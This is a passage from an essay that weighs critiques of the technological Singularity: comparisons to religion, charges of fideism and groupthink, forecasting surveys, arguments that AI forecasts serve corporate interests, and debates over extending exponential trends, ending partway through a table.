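Some religious people welcome the connection. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees with another writer that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but compatible with religious views. Geraci and Robinson regard advocates of immortal uploaded minds as doing religious work, which makes them competitors of the churches and not simply opponents of religion.

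### Belief that outruns the evidence

A similarity in reasoning would be more damaging. Proudfoot's best example concerns Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. Suppose that after Ann's death, a machine copies the pattern of her brain into two computers. If having the same pattern makes someone the same person, each copy is Ann. The copies must then be one person, because two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other. Yet one may live on the internet while the other occupies a robot near a distant star, and they may never have a thought in common again.

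Moravec accepts that both copies are Ann at first and says they gradually become different people. But if each later person is still Ann, then by the same reasoning they are again identical to each other. Proudfoot considers possible solutions, such as allowing statements of identity to be partly true, and finds that each has its own difficulties.

Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, and that it would not become him if he then died. He nevertheless writes, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what seems false to our own understanding. The comparison is a little harsh, since people often keep a theory that has an unsolved puzzle because the alternatives look worse, and Kurzweil says openly that this is his philosophy. But somebody who expects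 to survive death because of the theory is relying on it heavily.

In a chapter of the same book, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make a similar charge against the capability claim. They call Singularitarians fideists, people who believe something important without adequate evidence. They examine a version of Good's argument with three premises: people will build a human-level artificial intelligence, it will build one above human level, and the second will build one far above human level.

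Bringsjord and colleagues graded the premises on a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The scale runs from certain down through evident, beyond reasonable doubt and probable to counterbalanced, where the evidence is equal on both sides. They judged that the first premise is not certain, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can. They did not find it evident either, since any toddler used language better than a machine. They also wrote that in 2012 no computer could take a mathematical description of an arbitrary function and write a program to compute it, even for the simple functions that beginners practice on.

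They thought the premises were not even probable. Chips already moved signals far faster than brains did, yet no machine could program as well as a mediocre novice. No one had explained what intelligence above human level would consist of, apart from speed. They added that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the Singularity will not happen.

Vinge answered that pure deduction is not much use outside mathematics. People who plan for an uncertain future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. As a modest example of intelligence above the human level, he proposed a machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster. He did not mind if some entrepreneurs had a little blind faith, because without it the world would have fewer failures but also fewer wonderful innovations.

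Some of the specific evidence the three critics asked for has since appeared. Language models now write programs of the kind they described, and much harder ones. People who consider the first premise probable today therefore have better grounds than those who did in 2012. But the new evidence doesn't show that the believers of 2012 reasoned well, because a prediction made for bad reasons can still come true.

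An argument with probable premises can also have an improbable conclusion. If the first of three premises has a probability of 0.7, and each later one has a probability of 0.7 given those before it, the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Superintelligence might come about in some other way, so its probability is at least 0.34. Still, someone who concludes that the Singularity is inevitable because each step is likely has gone well beyond the evidence.

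### Whether anything could refute the forecast

Luciano Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, thought no evidence could unsettle belief in the Singularity. His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in 2015 in a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, described a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas: superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, it may well dominate humanity, and the present generation must either prevent it or make it benign. He repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon.

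Floridi complained that believers choose dates near enough to be worrying but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. When pressed, they retreat to saying that we would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared. Floridi agreed, but pointed out that the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Or they say only that superintelligence could develop. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, contrasted this with saying that an earthquake could happen in Japan.

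We take the prospect of an earthquake in Japan seriously because Japan has had many and geologists understand the cause. Singularitarians who want their prediction taken as seriously have to offer comparable evidence, such as a record of machines taking over one intellectual task after another. Pointing out that nobody has proved superintelligence impossible is not enough.

Floridi's claim that the belief is irrefutable goes too far, however, because it includes predictions that can be refuted, and he bet against one himself. In 2013 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi promised to eat a plateful of eggplant, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, the annual Turing test contest, before 16 July 2018. No program had won it by that date.

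Floridi also wished that Singularitarians were as bold as Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet. Metcalfe promised to eat his words if the internet did not collapse in 1996, and in 1997 he put his article through a food processor and drank it. But Kurzweil had made a similar commitment by betting with Kapor. Floridi made fun of the date, 2029, because it falls after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday. If anything, the date counts in Kurzweil's favor, since at 81 he would have a fair chance of being alive to answer for a wrong prediction.

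A better test of believers' reasoning is how they respond when a prediction fails. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community that began in 1919 in Bedford, England, which its members believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. They campaigned for the bishops of England to come and open a sealed box of prophecies. The bishops never came, so the contents of the box could not disappoint anyone. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return.

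Singularitarians have made dated predictions that could be proved wrong. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, and Vinge's range ends in 2030. If both predictions fail, it will be informative to see which singularitarians change their minds and which reinterpret the dates.

### Prophets and insiders

In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls being the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people he describes as true believers. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies. Horgan replied that science had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. He also said that he had once turned into a godlike cosmic computer during a drug trip and had not enjoyed it.

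Horgan thinks people too clever to worship God are worshipping technology instead, in the hope of never dying. He used to find this funny but now finds it frightening, partly because ChatGPT surprised him and partly because some of the world's richest men have adopted versions of the belief.

His vivid account is an anecdote about one audience, and some of its details count against the charge. The organizers had invited a critic and put him on stage with their most famous speaker, and his joke got a laugh. Sects that want to protect their members from doubt seldom do this. But the organizers may have wanted only a token skeptic, and we can learn little from one debate about what people said to each other afterward.

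Joi Ito made the same complaint about a larger group, Silicon Valley. In his manifesto against reduction, he argued that groupthink and financial success reinforce each other there, with little to restrain either. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to value agreement over finding out whether it is right. Ito offered this as an observation and did not measure it.

Such a group could become overconfident even if every member is sensible. Suppose that a thousand engineers separately estimate the chance that the Singularity will arrive by 2045, and their average is 20%. The fifty with the highest estimates, who average 70%, start going to conferences about it. Nobody has changed their mind yet, but each of them now meets dozens of intelligent people who agree, and may take this as independent confirmation when it is mostly the result of who chose to attend. Their estimates then go up,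 and a skeptic who attends feels out of place and leaves.

Status can make this worse, because a speaker who names a year is more quotable than one who doesn't know, so audiences hear more from speakers who name one. These speakers also lack the quick feedback that shows overconfident weather forecasters their mistakes the next morning, since a person who makes a forecast for 2045 can finish a career before anyone checks it.

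### What surveys and forecasting studies have found

These mechanisms are plausible, but they would apply equally to investors, economists or climate activists. Researchers have to compare groups to find out how strongly the mechanisms affect beliefs about AI.

The survey that Bostrom used, which he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller, included people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, who were likely to be enthusiasts, and some of the most cited researchers in AI. The median conference-goer gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the median cited researcher gave it the same chance by 2050. Enthusiasts did expect it sooner, as self-selection would predict, but a ten-year gap is small given that critics accuse them of belonging to a cult. The survey's low response rate makes even that gap uncertain.

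In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who both worked at institutes concerned with superintelligence, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The most common choice was a date 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to Floridi's suspicion about convenient dates. However, experts and non-experts chose that range equally often, and both groups' predictions closely resembled earlier ones that had failed. This is evidence that people in general, not just a community of believers, are bad at predicting when AI will reach human level.

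The most ambitious comparison was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument, with prizes for being persuasive, hardly narrowed the gap. Worry about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the specialists had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

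That last pair of figures could be a sign of groupthink, but people may also go to such meetings because they have studied the risks and become worried. The tournament provided one small check on who was right. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

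That result counts against the idea that distance from the subject is enough to make a person's judgment sound. It does not show who is right about extinction, which is a very different kind of question. A median of 3% is also far from religious certainty, although it would be a very high risk by the standards of air travel.

None of these studies tested people who call themselves Singularitarians, and the evidence that they in particular are overconfident is anecdotal. One example is a columnist's reply to Floridi in The Next Web (2016), which certainly has the tone of a believer but is only one person's writing. The columnist appealed to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and declared that anyone who failed to see the danger was either willfully ignorant or woefully naïve.

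### Replies to the comparison

The most obvious reply is that a belief can have a religious origin and still be true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's geometry in the heavens when he found that the planets move in ellipses. Proudfoot suggests that the fear of death draws people to digital immortality, as psychologists have proposed for belief in an afterlife, but she grants in a note that this does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis.

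Motives do affect how much weight we should give someone's opinion. If Kurzweil would have believed in digital survival whatever the evidence, his belief is not evidence that it is possible. We would then have to ignore his confidence and look at his price data, which are the same whoever collected them.

Eden objects to how the comparison affects the discussion. Scientific controversies often reach the newspapers, he says, but criticism of concerns about AI is unusual because it "delegitimises the debate" by telling the public that there is nothing to argue about instead of answering the arguments. His example is a think tank that treated Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as enemies of progress. This was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which, according to Floridi, gave its annual Luddite Award in January 2016 to a "loose coalition" of people who had raised alarms about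 AI. Its president deplored their "feverish hand-wringing".

Eden also complains that critics attack the plots of films instead of researchers' hypotheses. Floridi is vulnerable to this objection because he explains what he means by "true AI" with a list of characters that includes HAL, C-3PO and the AI voice in *Her*. He then advises philosophers not to engage with either side, quoting the passage in which Virgil tells Dante to look at certain lost souls and walk on.

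Some forecasts deserve ridicule, and Floridi gives arguments along with his jokes. Eden himself ends by hoping to rescue the subject from "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines". But joking about the Rapture doesn't help establish whether a machine can design a better machine.

Yudkowsky's reply is more unusual because it concedes a good deal. In his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that any group with a shared goal drifts toward cultishness, whether the goal is good, bad or silly. A group needs constant effort to stay sane, just as a house in summer needs constant cooling. The drift happens because supporters are human, even if their cause has no hidden flaw. In a related essay, he explained that a failed prophecy can strengthen a sect because the members with the most doubts leave first, which raises the average conviction of those who remain.

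If Yudkowsky is right, signs of cultishness among Singularitarians are weak evidence about whether their forecast is true, and it is more useful to ask how hard a group works to avoid becoming more cultish. But a group can know about this danger and still not avoid it, and Yudkowsky himself had once graded Singularitarians by percentages of commitment, a practice likely to reward zeal. Outsiders cannot judge the group's effort from his essays alone. They would have to see whether people who disagree stay in the group and keep their standing.

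Proponents can also point out that many of them state probabilities, which is an improvement on prophecy because we can score probabilities. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. This method penalizes false certainty more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 99% chance gets a penalty of 0.98, twice the 0.49 for someone who gave it 70%.

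The method works well for people who make many forecasts. If a forecaster assigns a 70% probability to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, we have reason to trust her. But the Singularity can happen only once, and no single outcome would show that 70% was the right number. Proponents who want credit for their probabilities should therefore assign them to many smaller events that come sooner, as the tournament participants did. Otherwise, a percentage may show only how confident they feel.

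### The church of the deniers

Floridi described a second church, whose members he called AItheists. They start from something like Searle's point that computers only shuffle symbols, and conclude that AI does not exist and cannot cause any problems. Floridi thought their faith was as misplaced as that of the first church. He noted that what computers supposedly cannot do is "a conveniently movable target". For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and *What Computers Still Can't Do* twenty years later.

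Floridi counted Searle as an AItheist, and reported that Searle, reviewing one of Floridi's books, had accused him of believing in true AI. Floridi places himself between the AItheists and the believers in true AI. He holds that machines are doing more and more things better than we do without being intelligent, much as a dishwasher does the dishes. He thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse them. He considers worry about superintelligence a luxury of rich countries when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water, according to 2019 figures. In the 2016 essay, he wanted the smartest possible technology used against evils such as famine and poverty.

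In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Simeone (2022) treats both Floridi and Bostrom as authors whose choice of narrative shapes how readers imagine humanity and its future. This is fair, and the tests that critics apply to Singularitarians should apply to Floridi too.

The first test is whether any evidence could change his mind. In 2022 he wrote that the right answer about true AI was "not now, not never", and he criticized experts who timidly said "not yet". He said current and foreseeable machines have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that no number of zeros will ever add up to more than zero. He invited opponents to show that something in computer science makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. But he had already classified every success as skill without intelligence, so it is hard to see what a machine could do that would count. In an interview with Public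 Seminar (2025), well after ChatGPT arrived, he still traced the capacity for meaning to biology, and credited dolphins, dogs, cats and birds with some of it.

Floridi may be right that machines do not think, but it does not follow, as he concludes, that we can disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI. The threat never depended on whether machines think, and by his own account they already land aircraft and beat the world's best Go players without intelligence. The comparison with a dishwasher is reassuring because a dishwasher does only one thing.

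Bringsjord and his co-authors do better on this test. They named something that machines could not do, so everyone could see when machines started doing it. Horgan's result is mixed. He admits that ChatGPT surprised him and that the new systems are here to stay, yet he stands by his 2008 description of the Singularity as a pseudoscientific fantasy. This is consistent if he means immortality and galactic cyborgs, but less so if he means machines that outperform people, because he has not said how much more they would have to do before he reconsidered.

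Skeptics may also select one another and reward boldness, but nobody seems to have measured this, so the evidence is again only anecdotal. Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that we should take the Singularity seriously because people had once thought flying impossible. Floridi rightly answered that the same reasoning would make us take anything seriously, including our own immortality. The colleague was not persuaded, and Floridi concluded that anyone silly enough to accept the argument was probably too silly to understand what was wrong with it. The columnist who called Floridi willfully ignorant dismissed him in much the same way.

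## The charge that the predictions serve money and power

Horgan stopped finding the Singularity funny partly because some of the world's richest men had adopted versions of the belief. Other critics care more about what these men gain than about what they believe. They argue that a company that expects to build a superintelligence can ask investors for far more money than one that sells ordinary software, and that politicians are more likely to listen to it. Ito had compared companies that pursue growth for its own sake to cancers, but these critics try to explain how a forecast helps a company grow.

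### How a forecast could bring in money

The fullest version of the argument comes from James O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay that the magazine Noema published in December 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies predict that they will soon build machines far more capable than people, which could end poverty or end humanity.
2. Investors and governments respond with money and attention, because the stakes seem too high for ordinary standards.
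3. Money and attention are limited, so less is left for the harm that existing systems do, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement a handheld device controls.
4. People hear the prediction so often that it begins to look inevitable, and they discuss how to build the machines instead of whether to.
5. The companies that made the prediction end up deciding what gets built, and they profit from it.

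The claim about money is the easiest to support. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI, which had not shown that it could cover its costs. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies like OpenAI first used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to name a goal, and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". But Microsoft also had an ordinary reason to invest, since it built OpenAI's models into many of its own products.

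The claim about attention is more doubtful. O'Sullivan points out that an American executive order on AI placed its heaviest obligations on future systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, but he adds that the order also covered civil rights and labor, and that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, that headlines about an AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but regulators with a fixed budget may behave differently.

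Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes Lesan AI, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models did poorly in those languages. This is only one account, from someone with a stake in it, but it shows how exaggerated beliefs about what general systems can do could deprive useful specialized ones of funding.

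In O'Sullivan's account of inevitability, the prediction attracts researchers and money, and the future then narrows to match it. If so, the hype makes superintelligence more likely, provided that money and talent can produce it at all, which is awkward for anyone who also thinks the forecast is false. O'Sullivan also shares Floridi's suspicion of convenient dates, because AGI always seems to be five to 20 years away. Kurzweil's date of 2029, however, has not moved.

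### TESCREAL and the link to eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres asked why anyone wanted to build AGI in the first place. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the movements they now criticize. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they attributed the race for AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

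- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to overcome human limits.
- Extropianism is an early, libertarian form of transhumanism that favors boundless expansion.
- Singularitarianism expects the Singularity.
- Cosmism wants our descendants to spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, not the older philosophical doctrine.
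- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future and the enormous number of people who might live in it.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes how critics traced the movements to eugenics, using the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging "fit" people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians organized the first modern transhumanists in the late 1980s, and one of them coined "Singularitarian".

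Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survived along with the ideas. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, lists racism and ableism among them. The evidence includes 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by "intelligence". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

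This is a good reason to ask whom the builders of AGI have in mind when they promise to benefit humanity. It explains less well why people expect superintelligence. Good's argument that machines could design better machines does not depend on any claim about human heredity, and disreputable origins do not refute a belief any more than religious origins do. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their complaints about utopian thinking to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

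The financial history is stronger evidence, because people with these ideas helped to pay for the start of the AI race. The investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million and was an early backer of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in about its first year, $500 million came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. But Microsoft's $13 billion is many times larger than these sums, and an ordinary wish for profit is enough to explain it.

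Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on anyone's ancestry or motives, that a system meant to do everything has no specification to test it against. Engineers can test a bridge against the load it is supposed to carry. Meta advertised its model Galactica as able to summarize papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Testers can sample a general system's abilities, as a medical exam samples a doctor's knowledge, but they cannot be sure they have covered the uses that will matter.

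### Becker's case against the promises themselves

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, also argues that the predictions suit the people who make them. His 2025 book, *More Everything Forever*, discusses superintelligence along with other favorite projects of technology billionaires, such as settling Mars and escaping death. Becker thinks these visions appeal to the billionaires because they turn every problem into a technical one, make business growth look like a moral duty, and offer a way past all limits, including mortality.

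Besides questioning motives, Becker argues that Mars would be a terrible refuge, with dangerous radiation and poisonous soil, and that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This kind of argument should come first, because pointing out the planners' interests does not show that anything is wrong with the plan. Once a critic has shown that the plan will not work, those interests can help explain why clever people promote it anyway.

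The case against settling Mars doesn't carry over to superintelligence, however, because computers don't need breathable air. Becker's case against superintelligence relies on doubts about Kurzweil's exponential trends and about whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep accumulating. Whether those doubts are right depends on the evidence about computers and minds, not on what the billionaires hope to gain.

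### Does the label group people who disagree?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan objects that many people hold one of the seven beliefs without the others. For example, an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. "All too often, Torres depicts TESCREALism as a monolithic ideology," Brennan writes. Asterisk has ties to effective altruism, so it also has a stake in the dispute, but readers can check Brennan's examples.

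The clearest disagreement among the people Gebru and Torres both count as TESCREALists is between Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who would want opposing laws on AI. Yudkowsky expects AI to wipe out humanity and wants to halt research indefinitely. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and holds that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths.

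Brennan concedes that the label explains something. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice how much they agreed on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will become very strange very quickly. Torres makes a similar point in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), calling the quarrels family disputes among people who share nearly everything else. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Grba argues that speculation about AI serves the industry, but grants that effective altruism and the study of existential risk are not monolithic.

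A label for shared assumptions is useful to a historian but less useful for showing whom a forecast serves, because that question depends most on the differences between the people who share them. A company that sells AI could operate comfortably under Andreessen's preferred policy, while Yudkowsky's would shut down the company's research.

### People who warn without a company to promote

The argument from interests is especially hard to apply to people who seem to lose by their predictions. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, describes the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, a nonprofit with eight employees. One of them, Mike Winer, gave up a promising career in physics in 2024 to look for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system will do. Other people in the movement have postponed having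 children or stopped saving for retirement.

These people hardly seem like salesmen for OpenAI, but their sacrifices show only that they are sincere, as the last member of the Panacea Society also was. The movement also has money. DAIR points to a $665 million gift from one cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI. That sum can pay for many careers, and people whose salaries depend on a danger have some reason to keep believing in it.

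People can also have an interest in dismissing AI. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Liron Shapira criticizes Casado for saying in 2024 that AI was basically statistical models and simulations. Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Andreessen co-founded, expected only gradual progress and opposed regulation. Andreessen called AI the greatest invention in history, but both men's conclusions favored leaving the industry alone. Knowing the firm's interest would have helped us predict their views on regulation, but not their forecasts.

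Some critics see self-interest in whatever the industry does. Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, notes that leading figures in Silicon Valley have begun to call publicly for a slowdown, but he still considers them more dangerous than the technology. He may be right about them, but if boasting, reassurance and alarm all count as signs of the same motive, we cannot use that motive to judge which of the three is accurate.

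### How much a motive should count

A roofer who says your roof needs repair may be right even though she wants the job. Her interest is a good reason to check the roof, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

An AI company's motive for endorsing a forecast can be a reason to ignore the endorsement, but not to count it against the forecast. Suppose you give the forecast a 20% chance of being true before the company endorses it. If the company would endorse it with a probability of 0.9 whether it was true or false, your estimate should stay at 20%. If the company would endorse it with a probability of 0.9 when it was true but only 0.6 when it was false, your estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

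The forecasts of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, are a good test of this charge because they closely match his company's interest. He has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". In MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo*, Gebru says that OpenAI uses its mathematical results to impress the public and investors with a false story about superintelligence, while AI companies are racing to sell shares. She complains that politicians act on press releases instead of consulting mathematicians.

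That is good advice, and it helps separate Altman's forecast from the results that supposedly support it. We should give his confidence almost no weight, but a mathematical proof is correct or incorrect whoever paid for it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. Anthropic had as much to gain from this news as OpenAI had from its own results, but mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company. The hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and its proof with the help of AI is strong evidence that machines can contribute to extremely hard mathematical work. It is not evidence that energy will be unlimited or that a machine will surpass people at everything else by any particular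 date.

The same month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, issued a forecast that conflicted with his company's interest. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, and he urged the industry to leave its "default path". A member of Congress responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, either of which would be very expensive for Meta.

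Even here, Wang's statement conflicts only partly with Meta's interests. A company that has spent heavily on AI would want investors to hear that "superintelligence is arriving." The call for a different path goes against Meta's interest, but Wang addressed it to the whole industry, and a company that trails its rivals might gain if everyone slowed down. His warning would be better evidence of what he believes if Meta gave up something valuable because of it, though that still would not show that he was right about AI.

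### Who decides what to build

The argument from interests is much stronger when it is about who controls AI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) asks who gets to choose the field's goals and what makes a goal worthwhile. Those questions would be reasonable even if every executive had good motives.

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he soon returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that it had never been about saving humanity, only about profit. That goes too far, because the employees may have been loyal to Altman for other reasons, and the board had not accused him of building something dangerous. But the board had the formal power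 to remove him and could not keep him out, which matters to anyone counting on such boards to stop a dangerous project.

The journalist Karen Hao argues that promises of salvation and warnings of doom have the same effect on the public, because both present the outcome of AI as inevitable and leave ordinary people no say in it. Revista P&M's *SXSW 2026* describes a conference discussion of a counterexample, Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which built its own language tools to preserve Māori and refused to license its data to outside companies. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He argues that people can debate predictive policing without understanding how a neural network learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

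O'Sullivan says explicitly that these proposals do not depend on whether AGI arrives. This makes his position stronger than a demand for public control based on the claim that superintelligence is a myth, because that argument would fail if somebody built one. If the capability claim is true, who controls the machines becomes a more urgent question. Wang, who runs AI at one of the largest companies competing to build superintelligence, has himself urged the industry to stop assuming that it is inevitable.

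## Whether exponential trends can be extended into the future

Kurzweil bases his claim about the pace of progress mainly on the price of computing. People who distrust his motives or the industry's can still check his figures, but they then have to decide how much they can infer from past prices about the next twenty years.

### From a trend to a transformation

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people make the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. As computing gets cheaper, companies also find it worthwhile to spend more on improving it. When one way of building computers reaches its limit, Kurzweil expects engineers to switch to another and growth to continue.

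Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same factor in every equal period. The best-known example is Moore's law in its two-year form:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/2)

Here N₀ is the number of transistors on a chip at the start, and N(t) is the number after t years. If the first chip has 1 million transistors, its successors will have 32 million after ten years and about 1 billion after twenty.

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, using 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time itself had shortened. It was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966, and one year by 2001. He also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end: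 10 × 2, plus 10 × 4, and so on up to 10 × 1,024, which makes 20,460. A smooth curve would give nearer 15,000. A larger problem is that progress, unlike computing speed, has no defined unit.

In the overview chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden and his co-authors set out the wider reasoning, which they call the argument from acceleration:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has long been accelerating.
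2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So a transformation of this kind is likely.

Most critics of the trend lines attack the second premise. Lanier had doubts about all three.

### Lanier's dinosaurs and Modis's milestones

In his postscript on Kurzweil, Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration by choosing Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and the Mars probes that had recently failed. The curve would show space exploration dying out, and Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget make this argument.

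Lanier then drew a curve of moral progress. The advances he counted, from American independence to animal rights, seem to come ever closer together, and a line through them rises steeply around 1969. He was nine that year, and he remembered the giddy feeling of accelerating change and how depressed people were when love did not conquer all.

A real trend can also stop. Many dinosaurs grew larger and larger, probably because they were competing with one another, and Lanier imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that their descendants would stand on their toes and touch the moon. A trend can also continue without producing the expected result. By Lanier's account, Time magazine predicted in 1966 that automation would free Americans from having to work by 2000. Productivity went on rising, but people kept their jobs. This example counts against the third premise because the technology advanced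 without bringing the predicted transformation.

Kurzweil replied that extra size may or may not help an animal, whereas a lower price for the same computing is always an advantage. He also said that the trend became clearer as he added machines to his graphs, since no calculator from 1901 gives better value than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, but it does not help with milestones, which have no prices to compare.

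The milestones in Kurzweil's chart came from Theodore Modis. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he took 302 milestones from 15 timelines and found that they clustered at 28 dates, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, the change must double if the gap halves, so any crowding of milestones counts as acceleration.

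Modis acknowledged weaknesses in his data. One timeline was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. A more basic problem, he suggested, was that people remember recent events better than distant ones, so in any century they might see milestones clustered near the present. When somebody told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years.

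He nevertheless extended the series in two ways. An exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year after that. An S-curve, which levels off, put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, looked back after twenty years, found none of the exponential's first three milestones, and concluded that the S-curve had been right. Someone else might count the smartphone or ChatGPT as a milestone. But nobody could have overlooked a new milestone every six days, so the exponential forecast did fail. That doesn't show the S-curve is right, though, and if the milestones crowd together only as an effect of memory, neither curve describes a real trend.

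### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Modis has a better argument that does not depend on milestones. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass, and more slowly as it runs out. In the simplest model of this, the logistic law, growth follows an S-curve because its rate is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period, but can never pass 1,000. After t periods it reaches 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ᵗ). Without the ceiling it would reach 2ᵗ.

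| Periods | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
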